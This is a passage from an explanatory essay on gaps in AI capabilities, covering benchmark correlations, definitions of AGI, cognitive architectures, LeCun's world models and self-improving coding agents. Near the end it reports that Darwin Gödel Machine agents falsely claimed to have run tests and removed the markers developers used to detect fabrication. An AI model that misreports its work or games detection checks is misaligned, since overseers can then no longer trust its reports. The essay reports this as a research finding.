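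Some of the correlation between benchmarks arises because later models are better at most things. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between models' rankings across 17 benchmarks (its notes on method give 15). Benchmarks from different categories correlated almost as strongly (0.68) as those from the same category (0.79). Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering many years tend to have higher correlations, since models released far apart rank similarly on almost any test.

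Krakauer tried to correct for this by subtracting the score that a model's release date would predict. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, so most of the general factor remained. But this correction removes only a steady trend over time, and two models released on the same day can still differ greatly in size and training data.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for model size. In Kearns's alternative, a model's size influences its abilities, which in turn influence its scores, with some measurement error. On results from a public leaderboard of open models, this approach fitted better than ordinary factor analysis and removed the dominant factor. It also predicted performance on new kinds of benchmark more accurately than methods based on scaling laws.

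If Kearns is right, a larger model may well improve in many ways at once, as Ruan and colleagues found, but improving one ability without making the model larger won't necessarily improve the others. The mathematics experiments tested this directly, and the effects on other abilities were mixed.

The effect of shared training data is harder to separate out. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and many open models are modified copies of others. Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models and removed near copies until 591 remained. Some of those would still have been derived from the same earlier model, so the sample was less independent than 591 unrelated people would be.

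The choice of tests matters too. If nine reasoning tests correlate with one another at 0.8 and a memory test correlates with none of them, the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is 1 + 8 × 0.8 = 7.4, so one dimension carries 74% of the variance across the ten tests. A reader who saw only that figure might conclude that memory rises with reasoning, although the two are uncorrelated. Researchers can catch this by checking each test's loading, but only if they included a memory test.

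According to *ADELE technical blog*, studies disagree about whether there is one factor or three partly because their test collections are too narrow. Psychologists needed decades to assemble a broad enough set of tests for people, and AI systems may need a different set.

### An ability that every model lacks

Including a memory test doesn't help if every model fails it completely. These are invented scores, in per cent, for five models:

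| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Coding | Lasting memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 30 | 50 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 50 | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| D | 70 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| E | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 |

Knowledge, mathematics and coding correlate with one another at 0.7, so the largest eigenvalue is 2.4 and one dimension carries 80% of their variance. The memory scores have no variance. A correlation is

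covariance of the two tests ÷ (standard deviation of one × standard deviation of the other)

and a standard deviation of zero makes this 0 ÷ 0, which has no value. The researcher has to drop the memory column, and she then reports a strong general factor with no sign that anything is missing. She would get exactly the same result if all five models had scored 100% on memory. Factor analysis can't distinguish an ability that every model has from one that every model lacks, though anyone who reads the table can.

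If we add a model F that scores 90% on the first three tests and 60% on memory, memory scores vary for the first time and correlate at 0.5 with scores on each of the other tests. This correlation arises because the first model with a memory also happens to do well on the other three tests, but it makes memory look like part of the general factor. Model E has the same knowledge, mathematics and coding scores as F and no memory at all, so a model can have those abilities without memory.

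The ECI can also miss an ability that every model lacks. When every model scores zero on a benchmark, the formula can fit those scores by making the benchmark's difficulty, D, very high, which treats the missing ability as a very hard test. The benchmark then has almost no effect on how the models compare. Epoch AI notes that scores near 0% or 100% reveal little about which of two models is more capable.

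### Abilities that moved late or separately

Lasting memory resembled the pattern in the last column of the table for at least two generations of OpenAI's models. GPT-5's ECI is about 24 points higher than GPT-4's, yet Hendrycks and colleagues gave both models a zero for lasting memory. Their scale is coarse and could have missed small improvements, but this ability clearly remained far behind others despite the large rise in ECI.

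Scores on interactive puzzles also rose late. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the highest ECI was already above 158, but the leading models failed nearly all of the benchmark. Their scores rose steeply over the next six months. A low score can therefore last through years of general progress and then rise quickly. This pattern fits better with the view that developers build some abilities late than with the view that they never build them.

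Differences between companies are evidence that developers' choices matter. Epoch AI's second component gave high weights to office work and computer use, and negative weights to understanding video and very difficult mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI calls the component "Claudiness" and thinks it reflects Anthropic's priorities, especially its work on coding agents. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence for the contingent world.

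Later models show the same pattern. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude did better on software benchmarks than their general scores would predict, and worse on mathematics. The mathematics gap shrank to less than a point in Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. It may have narrowed because Anthropic worked on mathematics or because other training also improved it, but the scores alone don't show which.

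Epoch AI suggests a better test: finding a benchmark for something unusual that no developer has trained for, and checking whether scores on it rise with the general dimension. Outsiders would struggle to choose one, because they don't know what the models were trained on. Developers may also start training for the benchmark soon after it appears, because benchmarks on which the best models do badly attract attention.

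## Whether the human list of abilities is the right one

Most lists of missing abilities start from what people can do. If people are the wrong standard, an AI system could lack some of those abilities and still have everything it needs.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that human intelligence isn't general. In their view, evolution made people good at what kept their ancestors alive, such as walking, handling objects and making sense of what they see. These skills feel easy to us but are hard to build into machines, while computers easily play chess, which we find hard, a mismatch known as Moravec's paradox. Scientific American dates the paradox to 1988 and gives the example of robots that can't fold laundry or twist doorknobs.

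Goldfeder and colleagues also discuss Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever. Programmers can now easily write software that beats him, so he is good at chess only by human standards. The researchers say that people think their own intelligence is general because they can't see their blind spots.

Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk objected in December 2025 that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They said a brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have little of each and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. For example, there are 2^1024 (about 10^308) rules for turning ten yes-or-no answers into a single yes or no.

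But nearly all of those rules are patternless, and nobody would want to learn them. The chess example shows that people play worse than computers, but generality is about how many different things people can learn. Millions of people play chess reasonably well even though evolution didn't prepare them for it.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues say that a good definition of the field's goal must be achievable, consistent and measurable. A system that can do anything computable is not achievable because finite resources spread over infinitely many tasks leave almost nothing for each. Definitions based on human abilities are inconsistent because they call a limited range of tasks general. OpenAI's definition is not measurable because the list of economically valuable tasks keeps growing.

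They propose a different goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI can adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people can't. It is measured by how quickly it learns new skills.

This definition keeps the human list of abilities as a minimum. For example, a lawyer can run a lawsuit for three years, and a system couldn't do that better without lasting memory or a very good substitute.

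However, the speed measure could miss that same ability. Suppose one assistant learns a firm's drafting rules in a minute but forgets them overnight, while another takes 30 minutes and remembers them. Over 250 working days, a lawyer would spend 250 minutes teaching the first and 30 minutes teaching the second, but the speed measure would rate the first higher.

Developers could also neglect adaptation altogether. Goldfeder and colleagues' main example of successful specialisation is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its developers did the adapting themselves when they chose its design and training for that one task. A company could get superb results in a hundred fields by building a system like this for each one, and still have no system that could learn a new task by itself.

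The definition also depends on which tasks are useful. Goldfeder and colleagues mention economic value and social agreement as possible criteria for usefulness but leave the choice to others. Whoever makes that choice will set the targets for research and could leave out an ability whose use isn't obvious yet.

### Strengths and weaknesses in an unfamiliar pattern

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the idea that all intelligent beings fit on a single scale of intelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are countless goals and environments, and no neutral way to decide how much each should count.

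For example, suppose three assistants have these scores out of ten:

| Assistant | Drafting | Memory | Total if both count equally | Total if memory counts for 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| C | 9 | 6 | 7.5 | 6.9 |

Whether A is better than B depends on the weight given to each ability. But C is better than A under any weighting that gives memory some weight. So a critic can say that A would be better with C's memory without first agreeing on a scale of intelligence.

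Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the human pattern of abilities "familiar intelligence" and describe AI as a "strange intelligence", which can combine superhuman skill with errors that few people would make. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* gives an example from 2025. Judges who had five-minute conversations with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 picked the AI as the human 73% of the time, yet leading models often miscounted the letter r in "strawberry".

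Researchers can alter an image so slightly that people see no difference but an image classifier gives the wrong label. Chilson and Schwitzgebel explain such errors by citing a 2019 study by Ilyas and colleagues, which found that classifiers were responding consistently to features that people don't notice. People have blind spots too, such as optical illusions. Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore argue that one bizarre failure, like a high IQ score, doesn't settle whether something has general intelligence.

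This is a good defence against a single odd mistake, such as miscounting letters, which seldom matters to a law firm. It is weaker against a failure across a whole class of tasks, such as forgetting, which affects every job that lasts longer than one session.

The strong general factor in language models' scores doesn't contradict Chilson and Schwitzgebel, since all the models could share a pattern of strengths and weaknesses very unlike a person's.

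Alison Gopnik, who denies that general intelligence exists, told Scientific American that different problems need different abilities, and that these can conflict. For example, because young children's minds are changing so fast, they learn quickly and flexibly but plan poorly for the long term. The psychologist Steven Pinker also considers the concept of general intelligence meaningless, though he accepts that the general factor in human test scores is a separate matter.

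If Gopnik is right that there is no such thing as general intelligence, then no ability is necessary for it. Critics could still say that a particular job requires a particular ability. Her point that abilities can conflict is a bigger problem for them, since adding a missing ability might weaken another, as when a network forgets old knowledge while learning something new. But adults both learn and plan, so a conflict between two abilities may make it harder to have both, but not impossible.

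### Measuring generality instead

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, suggest that researchers measure generality instead of intelligence. By generality they mean how broadly and reliably a system performs. They see no need to assume that intelligence is a real property inside the system, or that a fixed set of tasks can represent it.

Dhar and colleagues illustrate this with three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains her robot for all three sports and succeeds. The second trains hers only for handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. The third looks for a single "athletic intelligence" and fails because the sports make incompatible demands. But the first engineer's robot would face the same demands, and they simply assume that it can meet them.

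Their basic measure is a system's average performance over the tasks it might meet. Since an average can hide a weakness, they also look at how success changes with difficulty:

spread² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

generality = 1 ÷ spread

Here ψ(h) is the success rate on tasks of difficulty h, and h̄ is the average difficulty weighted by success. They take a small spread to mean that a system succeeds reliably on easy tasks and fails consistently once tasks get too hard.

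The formula can rate a less capable system as more general. A system that solves every task up to difficulty 2 and none beyond it has a spread of about 0.82 and a generality of 1.22. One that solves every task up to difficulty 10 has a spread of about 9.13 and a generality of 0.11. The first counts as about 11 times as general, even though the second can do everything it can and much more. The number is therefore misleading unless testers also report how difficult the solved tasks were. Testers must still decide which tasks to include, which was the problem with lists of abilities.

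### The claim that AGI is already here

In a February 2026 Comment in Nature, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that current language models already have general intelligence. Their fields include philosophy, linguistics and computer science. They keep the human standard but argue that critics apply it more strictly to machines than to people.

Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the four researchers' three levels of evidence for general intelligence. The first is ordinary conversation. The second is expert performance, such as gold medals in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people achieve. The researchers think leading models have reached the first two. They say a machine doesn't need to know everything to be generally intelligent, since no person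 does.

Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes Eddy Chen and colleagues' replies to several objections, including that language models have no world model, or internal representation of their physical surroundings. Chen and colleagues reply that having a world model requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. By that standard, a language model that correctly explains what happens to a glass pushed off a table has some kind of world model. But in 2025, the best models were barely above chance at spotting physically impossible videos, so they lacked part of this ability even by a purely behavioural test.

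The four researchers accept that language models don't form their own goals or act without a prompt. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent even though it only answered questions. Will Conner, commenting on Daily Nous, replies that general intelligence may require forming new goals when the situation changes. For example, a lawyer in charge of a case has to notice that a deadline has moved and decide what to do without being asked. Software that prompted the model to review the case every morning could supply some of this initiative, so initiative may not require a different kind of model.

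They also deny that learning slowly is a defect, because a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level is as good as one who took one year. That is true once both have finished learning, but an assistant that works for many firms never finishes learning, so a slower learner keeps making mistakes for longer at each firm.

Nature published several replies, including one by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus. A longer version of their reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argues that AGI originally meant flexible competence in new situations, which benchmark scores don't establish. It mentions pigeons that learned to pick out photographs containing people, including photographs they had never seen, without showing any broader ability to reason.

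Their best evidence is a study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed. But when there was little evidence, people often expressed less confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to stay confident. This is a difference in behaviour, so testers can detect it without knowing how either kind of mind works.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say that language models cope badly with novelty. This criticism is somewhat weaker now than when the Comment appeared, because scores on the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3 rose steeply between March and September.

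Vannacci (2026) objects in *AI and the human mind* that people built language models and know how they work, and that statistical prediction of text explains what the models do without any need to suppose they are intelligent. But we can know that a model predicts text without knowing whether it finds a year's rent by multiplying or by remembering a similar lease. A complete account of how brain cells work wouldn't show that people lack intelligence, either.

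Another objection is that behaviour is the wrong evidence. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the Comment to functionalism, a theory that identifies mental states by what they do. On Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin imagines an enormous table that lists a good reply to every possible typed conversation. It would pass any typed test and give a user every answer she needed, but nobody would call it intelligent. Nobody could build the table, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 possible sequences of 100 words, but Maudlin's argument is about what the word "intelligence" means and doesn't depend on building it.

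### Does intelligence need a body?

Eddy Chen and colleagues answer that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that the physicist Stephen Hawking's disability did not reduce his intelligence. Daniel Story points out on Daily Nous that Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do, then dismiss the demand for a body as a bias towards humans. Hawking grew up walking and handling objects, so his case shows that intelligence can survive the loss of most movement, but not that it can develop without a body.

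Some theorists think concepts depend on the body. George Lakoff and Mark Johnson argue that people build abstract ideas from physical experience, as when they speak of "grasping" an argument. Stevan Harnad's "symbol grounding" problem is how words can mean anything to a system that connects them only with other words.

*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) lists 23 requirements for any general intelligence, including symbol grounding. Bakshi keeps a requirement only if a system without it would fail across a substantial range of tasks, and if at least two fields of study support it. This is a sensible way to separate what intelligence needs from what humans happen to have. However, humans are the only example available, as Bakshi acknowledges, so two fields that both study people could agree on something that is true only of people.

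A body also lets its owner learn by acting. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *AI, embodiment and neuroscience* (2026) gives the example of pushing an object to see whether it falls. But Conner suggests that the important part is feedback from an environment, which doesn't require a human body. A coding agent, for example, gets feedback when it runs a program that returns an error.

Systems trained on text have learned a surprising amount without bodies. The Othello model tracked the board while learning to predict moves, though it used many partial rules. Bakshi reviews studies of theory of mind, which people develop through years of social contact. In one study, GPT-4 models matched or beat people on most tests but did worse at recognising social blunders. In another, language models did much worse when researchers reworded the questions. Text can evidently teach a system a lot about people,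 though perhaps not reliably.

This doesn't prove that bodily experience is unnecessary, because people with bodies wrote the text, and a language model may be using the results of their experience. If so, it should be most accurate about things people often write down and less accurate about things they rarely describe, such as how hard to grip a wet plate.

Whether control of a body belongs on the list depends on the list's purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude it because they want to measure only the mind, while Burnell and colleagues include it as a kind of output, like speech. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) draws on the psychologist Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences, which counts bodily skill as a separate intelligence.

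Researchers may also have left physical ability out for a less principled reason. Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI dropped the physical world once it was obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. If she is right, researchers removed an ability from the goal because it was difficult, which is the kind of narrowing that critics fear.

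### Which gaps remain

Without the human standard, a critic can compare a system with the same system plus the missing ability, on tasks that somebody wants done. Some claims of omission pass this test more easily than others:

| Claimed gap | Does it still count? |
|---|---|
| Lasting memory | Yes, for long tasks, unless a substitute works as well |
| Learning from few examples | Yes, where examples are scarce or slow to collect |
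| Recognising weak evidence | Yes, since confident errors cause harm whoever makes them |
| Acting without a prompt | Only for unsupervised work, and a harness may supply some of it |
| Control of a body | Only for physical tasks |
| Concepts based on bodily experience | Not yet shown, since text may supply enough of them |
| Humanlike inner workings | Not unless they change what the system can do |

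A list of human abilities can also have more gaps once the standard is no longer human. The Comment gives the example of an octopus, which can control its eight arms independently, as people cannot. SAI also includes useful tasks that no person can do. A machine might need abilities for those tasks that no human has, so no list based on psychology would include them. Nobody has listed these other abilities, so developers can't check them one at a time as they could with the human list.

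## Architectures that build more abilities in

A developer who doubts that training will supply every ability can design a system with a place for each one. One such design is a cognitive architecture, a fixed set of memories, processes and connections intended to support all of a mind's abilities. The idea came largely from a criticism of psychology.

### Why separate findings don't add up

In *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win*, Newell (1973) commented on a set of papers by leading experimental psychologists. He thought the papers were excellent, but couldn't see how they, or 300 more like them, would ever add up to an account of the mind. Psychologists seemed to be playing 20 questions with nature, asking one either-or question at a time, such as whether the mind works on several things at once or one after another. He listed 24 of these questions and 59 phenomena under study.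 Psychologists were still publishing new explanations of one phenomenon, how people recall lists heard in both ears at once, after 18 years and some hundreds of papers.

Newell blamed this partly on people's ability to do the same task by different methods. An experimenter who averages over the methods gets "garbage or, even worse, spurious regularity". Suppose ten people each learn a word pair in a single step, one on the first trial, another on the second, and so on. Average accuracy then rises by ten percentage points per trial, which looks like gradual learning, although nobody learned gradually. A benchmark average can be similarly misleading if a model remembers some of the answers and works out the rest.

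Psychologists had also studied individual mechanisms without what Newell called the control structure, which determines what happens next. Besides operations like addition and multiplication, a programming language needs a way to specify their order and the conditions for each. The legal assistant could likewise have a memory and notice contradictions, but still draft a bad lease because nothing makes it consult its memory when it notices one. Separate scores for each ability wouldn't reveal this problem.

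Newell proposed three remedies:

1. **Complete models.** Psychologists should build programs that actually perform the experimental task, control structure included, instead of drawing flow diagrams.
2. **One complex task.** They should explain a whole task in detail. In a study of mental arithmetic (such as 17 × 638), Donald Dansereau ran separate small experiments to measure how long each step took, then used the results in a model of the whole calculation. Newell suggested chess as a larger target.
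3. **One program for many tasks.** A single system should take the instructions for many different experiments and carry them all out. Alternatively, it could take a standard intelligence test.

Deep Blue showed that chess is a poor way to force a machine to have many abilities. Language models come surprisingly close to Newell's third remedy, since one program takes instructions for thousands of tasks. But Newell wanted that program to explain how people do the tasks, and a language model can do them without providing such an explanation.

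His complaint was about psychology, and he was more cheerful about AI, where new programs kept doing everything their predecessors did "and more besides". Defenders of today's methods could say the same of each new language model, so anyone applying his criticism to AI must also argue that higher scores can make it hard to see that a control structure is missing.

Newell spent much of his later career on the third remedy. According to Mind Hacks' *You can’t play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015), he presented an architecture called Soar as a unified theory of cognition and worked on it until his death in 1992.

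### One cycle of the Common Model

Soar runs on production rules, which pair a condition with an action. For example, a thermostat could use the rule "if the room is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off, turn the furnace on". ACT-R, which psychologists use to model human performance, and a newer architecture called Sigma have much in common with Soar. John Laird's *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022) explains that these similarities led to the Common Model of Cognition, which Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom published in 2017. The Common Model is an abstract specification for humanlike minds rather than a program.

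Suppose that somebody builds a program to this specification, and that it is drafting a lease for a firm that always asks for three months' notice:

1. Perception puts a description of the request into working memory, which contains whatever the system is using at the moment.
2. Procedural memory, which stores the rules, compares them all with the contents of working memory. One rule fits: if the notice period is unknown, look it up. The system chooses only one such action per cycle.
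3. The action places a cue in working memory. Declarative memory, which stores facts and past events, responds with the firm's three-month rule.
4. In the next cycle, the new fact makes a different rule fit, and its action sends a command to type the clause.

In people, a cycle is thought to last about 50 milliseconds, so processing even a short sentence takes many cycles. The Common Model has no separate module for planning. A system plans by running many cycles in which rules propose steps and simulate their results. An ability can therefore be present without having its own module if the other modules and the cycle can produce it.

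Soar adds a way to learn from being stuck. If two actions seem equally good, or none is possible, it registers an impasse and sets up a smaller problem to resolve it. Once it has an answer, it returns to the original task and saves the answer as a new rule, so it doesn't have to work through the same problem again.

Two weaknesses made these systems less popular in AI. Their designers had to write many rules in advance, and the rules worked only in situations that somebody could describe in formal logic, for which a lease would have been much too messy.

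### The same parts around a language model

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) points out that language models can fill both gaps. A production rule turns one string of symbols into another, and a language model does something similar when it continues a text. But a language model accepts any text, and it learns in training how probable each of an enormous number of continuations is, so nobody has to write the rules.

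Their framework, known as CoALA, puts the model inside a larger system with the traditional parts:

| Part | In a language agent |
|---|---|
| Perception and action | Software turns what the agent observes into text, and turns the model's text into commands |
| Working memory | Data that persist between calls to the model and supply the material for each prompt |
| Memory for events | A record of what the agent has done |
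| Memory for facts | A store of knowledge, which the agent may add to |
| Procedural memory | The model's weights and the agent's own program code |
| Decision cycle | Propose actions, evaluate them, choose one, carry it out |

A developer has to decide which parts the agent can change. Sumers and colleagues give the example of a shopping assistant that can add to its record of each customer but can't edit the shop's inventory or its own code. A law firm would probably want similar limits, so that its assistant could record a lawyer's corrections but not rewrite the program that decides when to ask her.

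The framework also shows what existing agents lacked. Sumers and colleagues compared five:

| Agent | Work | Long-term memory it can write to | How it chooses an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| SayCan | Kitchen robot | None | Scores a fixed list of 551 skills |
| ReAct | Websites and text games | None | Reasons, then proposes one action |
| Voyager | The video game Minecraft | Skills saved as code | Reasons, then proposes one action |
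| Generative Agents | Characters in a simulated world | Events and conclusions about them | Makes a plan for the day and adjusts it |
| Tree of Thoughts | Puzzles and short writing tasks | None | Proposes and compares several lines of thought |

Every part of the framework already existed somewhere in 2023, but none of these five agents combined them all. Tree of Thoughts compared several options but stored nothing afterwards, and Voyager and Generative Agents stored memories but acted without making such comparisons.

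### What later agents adopted

By 2026, developers had added many more of these parts. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) describes many successful agents whose designs follow older models from psychology or AI. But according to *Toward Formalizing LLM-Based Agent Designs through Structural Context Modeling* (2026), most agents still run a loop much like ReAct's, in which the model repeatedly observes, reasons about its next action and acts.

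Fan and Lan (2026) made the most detailed comparison in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*. They looked for the mechanisms of ten older architectures, including Soar and ACT-R, in eight general software frameworks for agents and 42 more specialised systems, and rated each match from 0 to 4. A system gets 0 if it only uses the same word, such as "reflection", 2 if it stores the right kind of information, 3 if it automatically acts on that information, and 4 if it also changes its future behaviour based on the result.

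Fan and Lan found that modern agents had adopted substantial parts of the older designs, including memories that adapt with use, recovery from failure and the learning of new skills. The remaining gaps were mostly in the connections between mechanisms. For example, each step of Soar's response to an impasse had modern counterparts, but they found no single system that identified the type of impasse, solved it in a separate workspace and saved the solution as a rule. Similarly, some agents estimate their uncertainty and others manage a computing budget, but they found none that combined the two with rules for when to interrupt the work and when to stop.

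This is the control structure that Newell found missing from psychology. However, the evidence for a gap is weaker than the ratings suggest. Each rating records the best example the reviewers found, so a 4 may be based on one research prototype that no company uses. Nobody had independently repeated the ratings. Fan and Lan also dropped one of their six original gaps when they found that a system called GraSP already filled it. They don't claim that filling the other five would improve performance, and they propose experiments to find out.

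Even parts with the same name can work differently. Soar keeps rules, facts and events in separate stores, and its design stops one from corrupting another. *Always-On Agents* (2026) observes that in many language agents, all three are pieces of text that differ only by a label. Suppose the other side's lawyer writes that "all notice periods must be six months", and the assistant saves the sentence. If the software mislabels it as a rule, rather than as an event in which the lawyer made a demand, the assistant may start writing six-month notice periods into every lease.

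### LeCun's design

The language model remains at the centre of CoALA. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed a different centre in his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. His design is built around a world model, which predicts how a situation will change if the system takes a particular action. A perception module estimates the current situation, and five more parts use the estimate:

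- The **world model** predicts the situations that would follow from a series of actions.
- The **cost** module rates how bad each predicted situation would be. Part of it is fixed, like pain or hunger, and part learns to predict future costs.
- The **actor** proposes actions and adjusts them until the predicted cost is low.
- The **short-term memory** keeps track of past, present and predicted situations.
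- The **configurator** sets up the other parts for the task at hand.

The system looks for the actions a₁, a₂, …, aₙ that minimise

C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(sₙ), with each sₜ = W(sₜ₋₁, aₜ)

where s₀ is the present situation, W is the world model and C is the cost. It carries out the first action, looks again and plans afresh. LeCun also allows for a faster mode in which the actor responds directly, without planning, as an experienced driver does on an empty road.

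He would train the world model by joint-embedding prediction. A network called an encoder turns the visible part of a video, x, into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A second encoder does the same for a hidden part, y. A predictor then tries to work out the second list from the first, and training reduces

error = |P(E(x)) − E′(y)|

where E and E′ are the encoders and P is the predictor. A model that predicted every pixel would have to guess the position of each leaf on a windblown tree. Here, the encoder can leave the leaves out of its list and keep the fact that a car is about to pass the tree.

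However, the error can also fall to zero without the network learning anything useful, if both encoders turn every video into a row of zeros. This is an extreme form of Chollet's shortcut problem. Developers usually prevent it by training only E and the predictor, and making E′ a slowly updated copy of E. In 2025, LeCun and Randall Balestriero proposed a simpler safeguard called LeJEPA, which penalises embeddings that don't spread out evenly. A simple classifier using frozen features from a network trained this way correctly labelled 79% of the images on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition.

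### V-JEPA 2 on a robot arm

Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, is the best-known test of these ideas on a robot. Its developers trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, then froze it and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video to predict the effects of moving an arm. To carry out a task, the system receives a picture of the goal, uses the predictor to test many possible movements, and makes the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal's embedding.

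They tested it on arms in two laboratories from which it had no training data. For comparison, they used Octo, a model that learns to imitate recorded robot actions:

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and put it elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and put it elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

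These results support planning with a learned world model, at least for short movements, but they provide less support for the complete architecture. In the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers gave the system extra pictures of the intermediate steps, such as the arm holding the cup. Breaking a task into steps is a job for LeCun's configurator, and his 2022 paper leaves open how the configurator would learn to do it. The experiment also left out the fixed costs, the equivalents of pain and hunger, because its only cost was distance from the goal picture.

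LeCun left Meta around the end of 2025 and founded a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, to develop world models. The case for his architecture still depends on someone building the parts whose work people did for V-JEPA 2.

### Letting a search design the system

Jeff Clune doubts that people should design the parts of an intelligent system at all. In a 2019 paper on what he calls AI-generating algorithms, he says researchers usually try to discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time, and must later put them together. He thinks combining them could be extraordinarily difficult, because there may be hundreds of blocks and they may interact in ways nobody understands. Newell had the same worry about combining psychology's findings.

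Clune would instead have a search process produce the design of the network, the way it learns, and the environments in which it learns. Like Sutton's bitter lesson, this approach favours methods that discover solutions over parts that people build in. Evolution on Earth shows that such a process can produce general intelligence, but it took billions of years, and nobody knows how much of that a computer could skip.

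The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), by Jenny Zhang, Clune and colleagues, applies the idea to a coding agent. Its name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. The Darwin version tests changes instead of proving anything. It begins with one simple agent, a frozen language model with tools for running commands and editing files, and then repeats these steps:

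1. Choose a parent from an archive of agents. Higher scores raise an agent's chance, and each child it already has lowers it.
2. Have the parent examine records of its failures on coding problems and propose a change to itself.
3. Have it rewrite its own code to make a child.
4. Test the child on coding problems, and add it to the archive if it can still edit code.

A child agent can enter the archive even if it scores worse than its parent, which preserves some of Lehman and Stanley's stepping stones. The rule for choosing parents also favours agents with fewer children. In the version Zhang and colleagues used, an agent with no children is three times as likely to be chosen as an equally good one with two.

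After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on problems from SWE-bench, and in a separate experiment from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a benchmark that uses several programming languages. The language model's weights never changed. The gains came from additions such as better editing tools, a record of earlier attempts, and generating several solutions and choosing between them. Runs did worse without the archive, or when the agent that made the changes couldn't itself improve.

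In 2023, Sumers and colleagues knew of no language agent that rewrote its own procedures for learning or making decisions, and they warned that such changes were risky. The Darwin Gödel Machine later gave some support to that warning. One of its agents falsely claimed to have run tests. When the system's developers tried to reduce this kind of fabrication, another agent got a perfect score by removing the markers they used to detect it.

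Later in 2025, Schmidhuber's group published the Huxley-Gödel Machine. The group had found that an agent's own score was a poor guide to how good its descendants would be, so the system chooses parents by the estimated success of all their descendants. This finding is direct evidence that scores can mislead a search for better AI agents, much as distance from the goal misled the search in the maze.

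This search is only partly open-ended, however, because coding benchmarks determine which agents look successful. None of the coding problems rewarded an agent for remembering work it had done a month earlier. Under Clune's full proposal, the system would generate its own environments, and some of them might reward that kind of memory. But somebody would still have to decide which of the endless possible environments are worth learning in.

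### A designed list can be incomplete too

Designers can leave abilities out of an architecture as easily as they can be left out of a benchmark. The founders of the Common Model of Cognition expected such gaps. USC ICT's *2017 Symposium*, a page for a meeting about the model, explains that the model covers only what researchers agree on, so an ability it lacks may still be important. *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (Laird, Lebiere and colleagues, 2025) would put descriptions of the system's own abilities and processes into working memory, where the system could reason about them using its existing rules. This would add a new ability to the model with very little new machinery.

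In *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, Bello and Bringsjord object that the model leaves out consciousness. They argue that disagreement about consciousness doesn't justify the omission, because researchers also disagree about working memory, which is central to the model. They add that making information available to the whole mind helps people bring all their beliefs and values to a decision. This benefit would matter for general intelligence, but a system might get it by sharing information widely, whether or not it had any experiences. Laird and colleagues have since related neural theories of consciousness to the model in a 2025 paper, which is included in a University of Michigan list of Soar publications.

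Designs for language agents also have gaps. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems* (2025) says that CoALA leaves open how agents should work with people, accept oversight or cooperate with one another. Kulveit and colleagues think benchmarks neglect similar abilities.

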